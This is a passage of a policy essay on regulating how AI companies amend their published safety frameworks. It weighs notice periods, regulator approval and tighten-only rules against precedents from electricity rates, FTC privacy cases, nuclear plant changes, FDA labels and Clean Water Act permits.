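Anthropic did best on evidence with version 3.0. It discussed only one alternative, which was to define the later safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It didn't discuss keeping the promise and relying on the exception for careless competitors, although Karnofsky did in his own post. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 had also dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explaining why. They guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic. Anthropic also didn't compare the old duties with their replacements. A table doing so would have had a blank beside each dropped item, which the company would have had to fill.

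OpenAI announced in 2025 that it now tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It didn't say in the announcement which of these tests persuasion fails. It also created "research categories" for risks that don't yet meet the tests, including nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI could have put persuasion there too, but it didn't explain in the announcement why it hadn't.

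Companies will resist the duty to report dissent more than the other requirements. If the law made them publish every objection, managers might keep objections out of writing. It would be enough to publish how the deciding body voted and the best argument against the change, without names. Anthropic already accepts something similar from outsiders. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires external reviewers of a Risk Report to say whether they disagree with the report's key claims, and why.

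Suppose the invented company wants to limit its screening classifiers to the free product. To meet the standard, it would have to publish both versions of the clause. It might report that testers got usable instructions for a pathogen in 14 of 200 attempts without classifiers and in 1 of 200 with them, and that paying customers would now use the product without classifiers. It would also say that it had considered waiting 90 days and that two of the seven members of its safety committee had voted to wait. All of this would fit on a page. The point of requiring these details is that they would be much harder to publish than "we have refined our safeguards to reflect our latest understanding of risk".

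### What notice would change

Even a good justification comes too late if the company has already released the model. Suppose the company loosens its framework on day 0 and releases the model on day 8. Its reasons are due on day 30, so the public could be using the model for 22 days before learning why the rules changed. The old framework required safeguard S, the classifiers and outside testing, which would have taken until day 90 to finish.

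| | Reasons within 30 days | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sees the new text and reasons | By day 30 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| New text takes effect | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| Earliest release without S | Day 8 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| Time saved by not finishing S | 82 days | 60 days | 30 days |

SB 53 leaves unclear whether a change takes effect before the company publishes it. The first column assumes that it does. A notice rule would settle the question, because the old text would apply until the notice period ended.

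Notice gives people time to react, and it also makes amending the framework less worthwhile for the company. The company amends its framework to save time, and each day of notice reduces that saving by a day. As the last row shows, dropping S would save only a month with 60 days' notice and nothing with 90. Some companies would decide that a month wasn't worth the criticism.

A company that plans ahead loses less, because it could give notice on day −22 and still release on day 8. That is acceptable, since the public would have had its 30 days. But a company might also file notices of changes it doesn't yet need, to keep its options open. Each notice should therefore name the date the change takes effect, and lapse if the company doesn't adopt the change then.

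Thirty days is probably enough for a public reaction, given how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI responded in the cases above. Anthropic also gives outside reviewers thirty days to comment on a Risk Report, which is much longer than most amendments. Sixty days would be a problem at the current pace of revision. The gaps between Anthropic's five versions from February to July 2026 were 37, 27, 27 and 43 days, so each new version would have arrived before the previous one took effect, and readers would have been comparing one proposal with another. Sixty days makes more sense if an official has to act on the notice.

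### Sixty days' notice for electricity rates

American electric utilities have been subject to a rule like this since 1935. Section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Rates and charges; schedules; suspension of new rates; automatic adjustment clauses* (2011), requires utilities to give the public and a federal commission 60 days' notice before changing their rates for interstate transmission and wholesale power, or any rule affecting those rates. They must file new schedules "stating plainly" what will change and when. The notice period was 30 days until Congress doubled it in 1978.

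The commission can let a change take effect sooner for "good cause", but only by an order that specifies the change and the date. It can also suspend a new rate for up to five months while it holds a hearing, if it gives its reasons in writing. If it hasn't decided by then, the new rate takes effect. If the new rate is an increase, the commission can make the utility keep accounts and later refund, with interest, any part it fails to justify. The utility has to prove that an increase is reasonable.

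Two details of this scheme would transfer well. The first is that a utility needs the commission's agreement to get an exception. The second is the required review of "automatic adjustment clauses", which let a utility's rates follow its costs without a new hearing. These resemble the competitor clauses in AI frameworks, since both let the terms change while the text stays the same. The commission must review such clauses thoroughly at least every four years and check how each utility uses them at least every two. A regulator could review competitor clauses the same way, but would need to do so far more often.

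The comparison fails in other respects. Letting a disputed rate take effect after five months is tolerable because customers can get refunds. A refund can't undo the harm from a pathogen, so it is more dangerous to let a loosened safeguard take effect by default after a deadline. The commission also has a legal standard to apply, since every rate must be "just and reasonable", while the American AI laws have no such test for a framework. And utilities often face little competition, so a two-month delay loses them some revenue, whereas an AI developer could lose its lead over competitors.

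### Objections and narrower versions

The most practical objection is that notice would delay urgent fixes. If a company finds that its classifiers miss a new kind of attack, it should not have to wait 30 days to strengthen its rules. A simple solution is to require notice only for changes that loosen a framework and let companies tighten theirs at once. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which did both, could then have taken effect in two stages, with the tightened clauses applying immediately and the loosened ones after the notice period.

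This makes it important how each change is classified, and the company would be the first to classify it. As with new readings, the test should be what a reasonable outsider would have expected from the old text. It should also depend on the company's duties, not on how often a safeguard intervenes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone build a weapon. This loosened a duty if Anthropic had promised to screen the topics it stopped blocking. If it had promised only to stop dangerous requests, and still did, it loosened no duty, and making biologists wait another month would have protected nobody.

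Some loosening really is urgent. Suppose a framework requires a monitoring tool, and the company discovers that attackers can use the tool to reach the model. It has to switch the tool off before a replacement is ready. An emergency exception should cover this case without covering a race to launch:

- The regulator must agree, as with electricity rates. If it can't answer within two days, the company may act and defend its decision afterwards.
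- The company may suspend only the clause that causes the danger, and must publish the suspension within a few days.
- The suspension ends after 30 days unless the company has given ordinary notice of a permanent change.
- A rival's launch never counts as an emergency, and the company can't release a new model that the suspended clause would have blocked.

Another objection is that a detailed justification could help attackers, which is a real concern for security rules. When Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, it gave any such insiders useful information. But companies can disclose a good deal safely. In 2024 Anthropic published a long list of planned security measures, including planting fake model weights to catch thieves, but kept the description general enough to protect sensitive details. Companies could redact the rest under SB 53's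 existing rule, and a law could also require them to send the full text to the regulator.

Legislators could go further and make the whole notice confidential. That would protect security details and spare the company from telling rivals that its next model is close to a threshold. But notice works by letting journalists, employees and the public react, and they would no longer see it. A regulator without the power to refuse a change could only ask questions. Confidential notice therefore works better as an addition to public notice, covering sensitive passages, than as a replacement for it.

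The objection that lawyers will write the reasons is harder to answer because it is correct. The frankest account of version 3.0 was Karnofsky's post, which opened by saying that the views were his own and not Anthropic's. No statute could have required that post, and a company worried about penalties for misleading statements might discourage similar posts. Requiring specific contents would help somewhat, because lawyers can make any general explanation vague but can't do much to obscure a side-by-side comparison of texts, a vote count or a test result. The law could also protect good-faith estimates of risk that turn out to be wrong, as SB 53 already does for reasonable statements, so that companies have less reason to leave them out.

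### Should the old text apply to models already in training?

Advance notice delays a loosened rule but still lets it apply to the model that prompted the change. American privacy law offers a way to prevent that. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, brought its first case over a material change to a company's privacy policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, had promised parents online that it wouldn't sell, rent or loan their personal information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company began renting out the information in April 2003. On June 20 it posted a new policy that allowed this, and it kept renting out information collected under the old one.

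The FTC called the rentals under the old policy deceptive because they broke an explicit promise. It also argued that applying the new policy to information Gateway already had was unfair, because this was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Gateway had promised to notify customers of material changes, and the FTC didn't accept that posting a new text was enough, since nothing on the site indicated that the policy had changed or how.

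Gateway settled without admitting a violation and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. The order barred it from applying future material changes to information it already held unless the people concerned expressly agreed, as the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) explains. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," an FTC director said. The agency took the same position in 2023 against 1Health.io, a genetic testing firm. In 2024 it warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms to train AI on customers' data, as VentureBeat reported in *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training*.

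The equivalent rule for AI would keep the old framework in force for any model already in training when the company gives notice of a looser framework. The invented company's model was close to threshold T before the amendment, so it would still need safeguard S, and only the company's next model could use the new framework. The company would then have much less reason to loosen its framework just before a launch.

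Gateway is an imperfect precedent for this. Parents gave the company information because of a promise, and the company could ask each of them to release it from that promise. The public gives an AI developer nothing comparable, and nobody can consent on the public's behalf. Gateway also ended in a settlement, which doesn't bind other companies. And the FTC (2004) told a correspondent that the order didn't change the requirements of the separate federal privacy law for financial firms. An AI developer could similarly argue that SB 53 already has its own procedure for changing a framework. Legislators who want this rule should therefore write it into the statute rather than wait for a court to read it into a general ban on unfair practices.

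They would also have to define when a model's training begins. Personal information has a collection date, but companies keep training and modifying their models. Google treated its Deep Think update as an older model, but under this rule a company that had just loosened its framework would want to claim that its model was new. The law could use the start of the main training run and treat later versions built on that run as the same model. The law would also need an exception for old duties that turned out to be harmful or impossible, and the company shouldn't grant it itself.

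The rule would have mattered for several past revisions. Claude Opus 4 was almost certainly in training before Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard, so the earlier, stricter standard would have applied to it. OpenAI would have had to assess o3 for persuasion. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework took effect six weeks before the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. If the model was already in training by then, the old entry-level researcher threshold would still have applied to it. But the rule wouldn't have preserved the promise to pause for models Anthropic started training after version 3.0 took effect.

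## Should a regulator have to approve changes?

A company that gives notice, publishes its reasons and keeps its old framework for models already in training can still loosen its rules for the next model. If a regulator had to approve changes, it could reject the looser rules.

The broadest approval rule would require a regulator's consent before any change. Nobody would have to judge whether a change reduces protection, but improvements would have to wait for consent too. A narrower rule would require consent only for changes that reduce protection. A lighter rule would let a change take effect after, say, 30 days unless the regulator objected. This would limit delays, but changes the regulator had no time to read would also take effect.

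US nuclear and drug regulators have long experience with the narrower and lighter versions.

### How nuclear plants sort their own changes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each US reactor partly on the basis of a safety analysis report. This describes the plant, how staff run it, and the calculations showing that it could cope with various accidents. Operators change their plants constantly, and the rule in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, lets them make some changes alone. An operator needs a license amendment first if the change would:

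- make an accident or a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of calculation that the safety report relies on.

If none of these applies, the operator records its reasons, makes the change and includes it in a report that it must send to the NRC at least every two years.

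The test about methods is the most useful one for AI. An operator may adjust a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", but it may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that one for the purpose. An operator may need approval to change how it calculates whether a pipe will burst, even if the pipe itself doesn't change. Similarly, a company that redefines a capability threshold changes how it judges a model without changing the model.

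NRC staff proposed that a "minimal" increase in the consequences of an accident should mean at most a tenth of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit, subject to a separate cap. If the calculated dose was 5 units and the limit was 25, a change could add up to 2. The 10% figure "lacks sufficient justification", according to a review published by the NRC. Small increases can also add up. Seven successive changes that each used a tenth of the remaining gap would leave less than half of the original gap, unless they reached the cap first.

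Emergency plans have a stricter rule, also in eCFR. An operator can change its plan without NRC approval only if it has shown by analysis that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets the NRC's standards. A change reduces effectiveness if it weakens the operator's ability to perform any function needed in a radiological emergency, and the rule has no exception for minimal reductions. To make such a change, the operator must apply for an amendment and explain why the weaker plan would still meet the standards.

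The comparison with the old plan therefore determines whether the NRC must approve a change, and the NRC's standards determine whether it should. The NRC can approve a weaker plan that still meets those standards. California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards, so if legislators only added an approval power, an official would know which edits to examine but would have no basis for deciding when to refuse one.

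### How drug makers change a label

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug together with its label. Under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), a manufacturer with new evidence of a harm can add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its paperwork, but generally needs the FDA's approval before weakening one.

Even a stronger warning must be based on new information, and the evidence that the drug causes the harm must meet the FDA's standard for labels. Most changes to the summary at the top of the label need approval, whether they strengthen or weaken a warning.

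The FDA sorts changes to how a company makes a drug into three groups, based on how likely they are to harm the drug's quality. The manufacturer needs approval for major changes and reports minor ones once a year. For most moderate changes, it must wait 30 days before selling the altered drug, and the FDA can stop the sale in that time by replying that the change needs approval or that information is missing. The FDA can therefore correct a wrong classification before the drug reaches patients, while the NRC may not hear for up to two years about a change that an operator made without its approval.

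A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve in advance a protocol that sets out the tests a certain type of change must pass. Later changes of that type may then qualify for a faster route. An AI regulator could likewise let a company replace a screening classifier whenever the new one stops at least as many of a fixed set of attacks as the old one. The company could then update its classifiers every week without seeking approval each time.

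Both systems start from something the regulator has already approved, whereas American AI laws let each company write its first framework without approval. If only later changes needed approval, a company would do best to start with a weak framework that it would never need to loosen. Legislators would therefore also have to require a review of the first version or set its minimum contents by law.

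### Workload, delay and mistakes

In 2015 NRC staff estimated that operators carried out about 475 quick screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year, according to an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General. That came to about 49,000 a year across all reactors, so the NRC could hardly have approved every one.

AI companies change their frameworks far less often. Even if all twelve companies in METR's comparison revised theirs as often as Anthropic did between February and July 2026, a regulator would receive about 130 new versions a year. If each took two people two weeks, about a dozen specialists could review them all, though an AI threshold is much harder to assess than a replacement valve.

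Delay is a more serious problem. The NRC's standard schedules have allowed eight months to review the transfer of an operating reactor's license and twelve to review an exemption. Newer schedules are about 47% shorter on average, but the NRC still set aside nine months to review an amendment that would let a fuel plant work with more highly enriched uranium. An AI company may release several models in that time. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade group, complains in *Is the NRC Ready to Meet the Moment?* that reviews have become longer and costlier as the agency has done more of them, though it concedes that its data are somewhat dated.

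Operators and officials have also disagreed about which changes need approval. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) described areas where industry practice differed from what NRC staff expected. The NRC (1999) then replaced the test of whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". Ten years later, the NRC was still clarifying what it meant to decrease an emergency plan's effectiveness.

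Serious errors seem rare. Inspections of plant modifications produced between 7 and 16 findings a year from 2013 to 2017, and the NRC (2019) rated none of them above its lowest level of significance. But inspectors check only a sample, so they can't know how many mistakes they missed.

The best-known dispute concerns San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California. Its operator replaced the steam generators in 2010 and 2011 after deciding that it needed a license amendment only for some technical specifications. NRC inspectors reviewed that decision and found no problem. In January 2012 a tube leaked. The radiation release was tiny, but more than 100 tubes showed unexpected wear. The operator closed the plant for good in 2013. Utility Dive reported that the closure would cost the plant's owners more than $1.4 billion.

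Members of Congress and public interest groups asked why the operator hadn't needed approval. Their questions led to the inquiry reported in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). A former NRC official told the investigators that a full review might have revealed the design flaw. According to Dapas, Dean and Tracy's *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (2015), the investigators also found that the operator's screening didn't mention changes to at least 14 methods of calculation. But these three NRC managers defended the rule, arguing that the operator's evaluation couldn't have taken into account the design error that caused the wear, because the operator hadn't recognised it. NRC staff still thought the change hadn't needed an amendment.

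When companies decide which of their own changes need approval, the regulator sees only the ones they know to be risky. If an AI company honestly overestimates how well its classifiers work, it will wrongly treat a change that relies on them as low-risk. A regulator that tested the classifiers itself might notice the mistake, but one that only read the company's argument probably wouldn't.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use estimates of accident risk to show that a change is minimal, and giving them more flexibility over emergency plans, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Separately, NRC staff have recommended changes to inspections that, with others already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. If both are adopted, operators would make more changes without approval, and inspectors would have less time to check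 them.

### Sorting three real edits

The table applies these tests to three edits from Anthropic's record, as if each had been in a compliance framework.

| Edit | Emergency-plan test: does it reduce any protection? | Plant-change test: does it add more than minimal risk, or change the method? | Drug-label test: does it only strengthen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2: the Trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers | No. The company acts alone | No. The company acts alone | Yes. The company acts at once |
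| 2.2: more insiders excluded from the security standard | Yes. It needs approval | Anthropic would say no, and act alone | No. It needs approval |
| 3.1: the AI research threshold redefined | The company can't easily show that it doesn't. It needs approval | It changes the method, and results can differ. It needs approval | Not clearly. It needs approval |

The insider exclusion plainly removed a duty, but Anthropic argued that it barely changed the risk. Under a test based on risk, the company could have used that argument to avoid review, even though it is the argument a regulator would most need to check. The law should therefore require review of any change that weakens a duty, and the regulator should consider arguments about risk only when deciding whether to approve the change.

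The redefined threshold is harder to classify because the April edit could make it either easier or harder to meet, depending on how one reads the February wording. The emergency-plan rule handles such cases by requiring a company to apply for approval unless it can show that it has kept its protections.

Companies could still avoid review by calling an edit a clarification. The NRC's rule on quality assurance programs lets operators make "administrative improvements and clarifications" without approval, and Anthropic described its April changes as mostly clarifying. An AI law could adapt the NRC's test for changes in methods. The company would apply the old and new wording to its current models and to those it expects to build soon, and would need approval if any result differed. This would reveal many substantive changes presented as clarifications, but with AI frameworks both results would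 depend on judgment.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but took on new duties to publish information. The emergency-plan test applies to each function separately, so the new duties wouldn't make up for the lost promise. A regulator could decide that the exchange was worthwhile, but Anthropic couldn't make that decision alone.

### Who could do the job?

| Candidate | Staff and funding | Access | Expertise |
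|---|---|---|---|
| New York's new office | Large developers pay its costs | Incident reports within 72 hours, and summaries of internal-use risk every three months | Its parent agency regulates banks and insurers, so it would have to hire AI specialists |
| California's agencies | Three bodies share the work | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Emergencies, litigation and state technology |
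| EU AI Office | An existing part of the European Commission | Signatories' unredacted frameworks, and the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Supervises the most capable models |
| A federal body | Congress would have to fund it | Whatever Congress let it demand | Could build on a federal centre that already tests models |
| Accredited private reviewers | Fees, which could make them dependent on the companies | Whatever a law or contract gave them | METR has done similar work, but few others have |

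The EU AI Office has the best access today, though it would need a new legal power to refuse a change in advance. In the United States, a federal body would be the strongest candidate. OpenAI points out in its compliance framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside of a classified context". A state office would therefore struggle to judge a change to a nuclear threshold, while federal officials could consult people with the necessary clearance. A single federal decision would also keep companies from facing conflicting state decisions on the same change.

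New York's office is the state body best placed to approve changes. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes, it will regularly receive information about risks inside companies, which would help it judge an amendment. Its rulemaking powers probably don't let it approve changes, so legislators would have to add that power. California would first have to choose an agency, since none of the three now reviews frameworks.

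Private reviewers could supply expertise that governments lack, but suitable ones are hard to find. Anthropic wants reviewers for its Risk Reports who understand how tests can mislead, have no financial interest in the company, and don't depend entirely on work from companies like it. It concedes that "no well-established organizations or procedures" exist for such reviews. A law could have private experts advise a public official, who would make the decision. This would avoid the constitutional problems of giving a private body the final decision.

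### Objections to approval

The delay may matter less than it seems, because a company waiting for approval to weaken its framework can still release models if it follows the existing one. A law could set a deadline for the regulator's decision. The NRC treats a weakened quality assurance program as accepted if the agency hasn't decided within 60 days. For safeguards against catastrophic harm, it would be safer to keep the existing framework in force until the regulator decides, and let the company ask a court to order a decision if the deadline passes.

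Requiring approval doesn't help if a company can no longer keep its existing promise. Suppose Anthropic had needed approval in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. If the regulator had refused, Anthropic might soon have had to stop while its rivals continued. If the regulator had agreed, the state would have accepted that a leading developer could go on without safeguards the company had once thought necessary. Karnofsky argued that such decisions shouldn't be left to companies, and requiring approval would give this one to the regulator. But rivals that had never promised to pause could continue without approval, so the regulator would also need powers over the whole industry to handle a case like this well.

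Approval could also make a weak framework look respectable, because a company might tell customers or a jury that the state had accepted its safeguards. Dapas and colleagues stress that an operator whose change passes the nuclear test must still follow every other safety rule, and that the test is not a final determination of safety. An AI law could state that approval only allows an edit to take effect and is no defence if the model harms someone. Some people would still take approval as an endorsement, so the regulator should publish its doubts along with its decision.

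Critics of regulation also worry about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. AI regulators would be especially vulnerable because they would depend on companies for information and might recruit from them or lose staff to them. Openness can partly protect against capture. When a nuclear operator applies for an amendment, the NRC notifies the public, lets people request a hearing and publishes its reasoning. Politicians can also put pressure on a regulator. The NRC's July proposal responds to a presidential order to revise its rules, so an approval power could become much weaker without any change in the statute.

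The hardest objection is that there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk from AI. Nuclear regulators have still argued about what "minimal" meant, even though they can calculate radiation doses and estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged. An AI regulator would often have to choose between two uncertain arguments.

A regulator could still decide some cases. If a company wants to replace a classifier, the regulator can test both versions against the same attacks. If a company wants to test its models every six months instead of every three, the regulator can ask how much their abilities grew between past tests. Thresholds for automated research are much harder to judge, since even METR and Anthropic staff with good access found the evidence difficult to interpret. If the company had the burden of proof, the old threshold would stay in such cases, even though it may be no better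 founded than the new one. The regulator could instead approve the new threshold on condition that the company keeps reporting results under the old one for a year.

### Approval inside the company

Companies already have reviewers who can see confidential evidence, question staff and decide on a change within days. A board can demand a better draft before anyone outside the company knows that a change is planned.

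Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it approves a change to the voluntary policy. The Trust can block some smaller decisions, such as Anthropic's choice of an outside reviewer, but it can only advise on policy changes, even a rewrite of the whole policy. Anthropic's changelog doesn't record the Trust's advice on any version, so outsiders can't tell whether the Trust objected when the company dropped its promise to pause.

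OpenAI's compliance framework is vaguer about its committee's role. The company's legal team oversees updates and decides which ones are required. Material updates then go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight". The framework doesn't explicitly require the committee to agree to a change, or to see it before it takes effect.

Internal approval is enough for changes that tighten a framework and for corrections that affect no duty. It can also help identify which changes those are. A law could require independent directors, or a body like the Trust, to certify that an edit doesn't weaken any duty and to publish their vote. They would have more reason to be careful than the staff preparing the next release.

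A company's own checks can't replace a regulator when the company wants to loosen its framework. Directors have to consider the company's survival and competitive position, while most of the people exposed to a catastrophe have no vote on the board. A company can also rewrite the rules on who must approve a change. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could confirm that the board followed the proper process in approving a weaker safeguard without assessing whether it should have approved it.

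## Should the law allow only changes that make a framework stricter?

A board or a regulator can approve a change that turns out to be a mistake. Legislators could instead forbid companies to loosen their frameworks. Under a tighten-only rule, also called a ratchet, a company may amend its framework only if everything that would have violated the old version would also violate the new one. The invented company could lower threshold T to cover less capable models, or add a monitoring system to safeguard S. It couldn't raise T, drop the outside testing or limit the classifiers to its free product.

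A rule allowing only stricter changes would have to apply to the company's duties even when they move to a different document. Otherwise a company could leave its old framework unchanged and designate a weaker document as its framework under the statute. The rule would also have to cover new interpretations of the old text.

### The case for a promise that a company can't withdraw

Under current laws, a company can withdraw a safety promise when keeping it would delay a launch. A tighten-only rule removes that option, so people who join the company because of the promise can rely on it. A chief executive whose investors want an early launch can tell them that the law forbids withdrawing the promise.

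The rule also requires less of the state than an approval power does, because an official only has to compare two texts and doesn't need a standard for acceptable safeguards.

### Why companies might promise less

When a company writes its first framework, it doesn't know how capable its models will be in two years, how hard the safeguards will be to build, or what its rivals will do. If it promises too much and can't loosen the framework later, it might be unable to release models for years, rather than just suffering some embarrassment. A cautious company will therefore promise only what it expects to manage even if things go badly. California's SB 53 allows this because it sets no minimum safeguards. The company will also hesitate over each later improvement, since it could never reverse one.

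Suppose the invented company is choosing between two promises. The strong one is safeguard S, with classifiers on every product and outside testing before release. The weak one is classifiers on the free product only. The company thinks the strong promise would be worth $50 million more in trust from customers and staff, but sees a 25% chance that keeping it would cause a delay costing $400 million.

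If the company can revise its framework, it would withdraw the strong promise rather than accept the delay, at a cost of perhaps $20 million in bad publicity. With a 25% chance of the delay, its expected cost is $5 million, so it makes the strong promise. Under a tighten-only rule, it would have to accept the $400 million delay, which raises the expected cost to $100 million, so it makes the weak promise instead. It would make the strong promise under this rule only if it put the chance of the delay below 12.5%.

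Suppose that releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, 0.6% with the weak promise and 0.1% with the strong one. Suppose also that a company that withdraws the strong promise applies no safeguards at all, which is probably too pessimistic. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each arrangement removes from an average model, first if all models are equally dangerous, and then if the models that make the promise expensive are four times as dangerous as the rest.

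| Rule and response | All models equally dangerous | Costly cases four times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Freely revisable, strong promise | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Tighten-only, company retreats to the weak promise | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Tighten-only, company makes the strong promise anyway | 0.90 | 1.58 |

If all the models are equally dangerous and the company makes a weak permanent promise instead of a strong one it can withdraw, the public loses about two fifths of its protection. The weak promise would protect the public better only if the company would have withdrawn the strong one more than 56% of the time. But if the costly models are also the most dangerous, the weak promise protects the public slightly better, because the company would have dropped the strong one for those models.

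The rule therefore works best for promises that a company is confident it can keep, or that it would otherwise drop for its most dangerous models. It works badly for ambitious promises that a company would usually keep.

### What companies and critics say about rigid promises

Anthropic has twice moved away from detailed early commitments. After a year with its first policy, it concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". Older versions of the policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond the company's current models. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 covers only the next level because the company now considers it "overly rigid" to specify more. If Anthropic had known in 2023 that it could never withdraw its promise to pause, it probably wouldn't have made it.

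Critics answer that a promise a company can drop was never worth much. One reader of Karnofsky's post argued that if Anthropic's commitments had always depended on its rivals, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy. A tighten-only rule would give companies a strong reason to state such conditions at the start, so the public would know what it could count on. Another reader said people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitments themselves. That distinction suggests a rule that lets companies correct their safeguards but not withdraw their commitments, though a company will try to describe a withdrawal as a correction.

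Williams and Freund prefer that a company openly withdraw a promise rather than keep it only on paper. This counts in favour of a weak promise that the company means. They also suggest some promises that would burden companies relatively little, such as requiring the board to sign off before the company deploys models above a certain level of capability. A company can predict the burden of such a promise, so a ratchet is less likely to deter it from making one.

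### When an edit is both stricter and looser

A tighten-only rule works neatly only if the new text is stricter than the old one in every case. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic replaced the placeholder autonomy tests named there with others it considered stronger. The old tests might still have flagged a model that the new ones missed, so a strict tighten-only rule could have blocked the improvement.

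Version 3.0 is a harder case because Anthropic rewrote almost everything at once. The table sorts its main changes, mostly as Williams and Freund describe them.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | Required, but Anthropic might lower them if a rival was careless | Required whatever rivals do | Stricter |
| Safeguards for later levels | Anthropic must have them ready or pause | Recommended for the whole industry | Looser |
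| A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No equivalent duty, though Risk Reports may include some of the analysis | Looser |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive assets | No separate category | Anthropic describes the model's capabilities and how it monitors them | Stricter |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered | Looser |
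| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Regular reports on overall risk, including some internal models | Stricter |

If a law compared the versions duty by duty, as the nuclear rule for emergency plans does, Anthropic couldn't have adopted version 3.0 as a whole. If the law instead required the policy to be stricter overall, whether version 3.0 passed would depend on how the reader weighed public reports against a promise to pause. Companies could exploit this test by replacing an expensive control with a broad duty that commits them to little. For example, Risk Reports cover far more than the written case about entry-level research did, but Anthropic can publish one without showing that the risk is acceptable.

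Comparing duties one at a time is therefore safer, even though it blocks some good replacements of one duty with another. The law could allow a company to replace a specific control with a broader duty if it showed that the new duty would cover everything the old control did.

A rule allowing only stricter changes wouldn't necessarily have made Anthropic pause, because it would have preserved version 2.2's exception for careless rivals along with the promise to pause. The rule's starting date would have mattered too. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's original policy reserved the exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. A rule that started in 2023 would have blocked that change, while one that started in January 2026 would have locked in the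 broader exception.

### The ban on weakening pollution permits

American water law has had a similar rule since 1987. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a state agency write the permit, which lasts up to five years. Section 402(o), reproduced in EPA's *Clean Water Act, Section 402*, generally stops them from putting a looser limit in the next one. Lawyers call this "anti-backsliding". The main exceptions are:

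- The discharger has substantially altered its plant in a way that justifies a looser limit.
- Officials have new information that would have justified a looser limit when they wrote the old one. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count.
- EPA finds that officials made a technical mistake or misread the law.
- Events outside the discharger's control make a looser limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy.
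- The discharger installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still couldn't meet the limit. The new limit can then match what it achieved.

Even under these exceptions, a new limit can't be looser than the current national standards for the industry or cause the river to violate its water quality standard. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010), a handbook for the officials who write permits, gives the example of a factory that has a limit of 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but discharges 100. New modelling shows that the river would meet its standard if the factory discharged 75. Officials can raise the limit to 75 but not to 100.

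Two of the exceptions would be especially useful in an AI law. If new test methods didn't count as new information, a company couldn't loosen a threshold just by changing how it measured its models. The other exception would require a company to build a safeguard and run it properly before claiming it was unachievable. Anthropic couldn't have used this exception for version 3.0, because it gave up the later safeguards in advance.

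### How the exceptions have worked

The Tenth Circuit's *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA* (2021) shows how far officials can loosen a limit despite the ban. A sewage plant in New Mexico discharged nitrogen and phosphorus, which feed algae, into a river that already failed its water quality standard. In 2017 EPA raised the plant's nitrogen limit from 18.9 to 37.8 pounds a day, cut its phosphorus limit from 2.16 to 1.67, and removed its limits on the concentration of both. A downstream ranch sued.

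The higher nitrogen limit came largely from a new calculation. The state had previously calculated how much nitrogen the river could absorb at its lowest flow, measured over the driest four days in about three years. It switched to the median flow over a year, reasoning that algae grow over a long period. The target concentration stayed the same, but the amount of nitrogen the river could supposedly absorb rose from 27.2 to 84.8 pounds a day.

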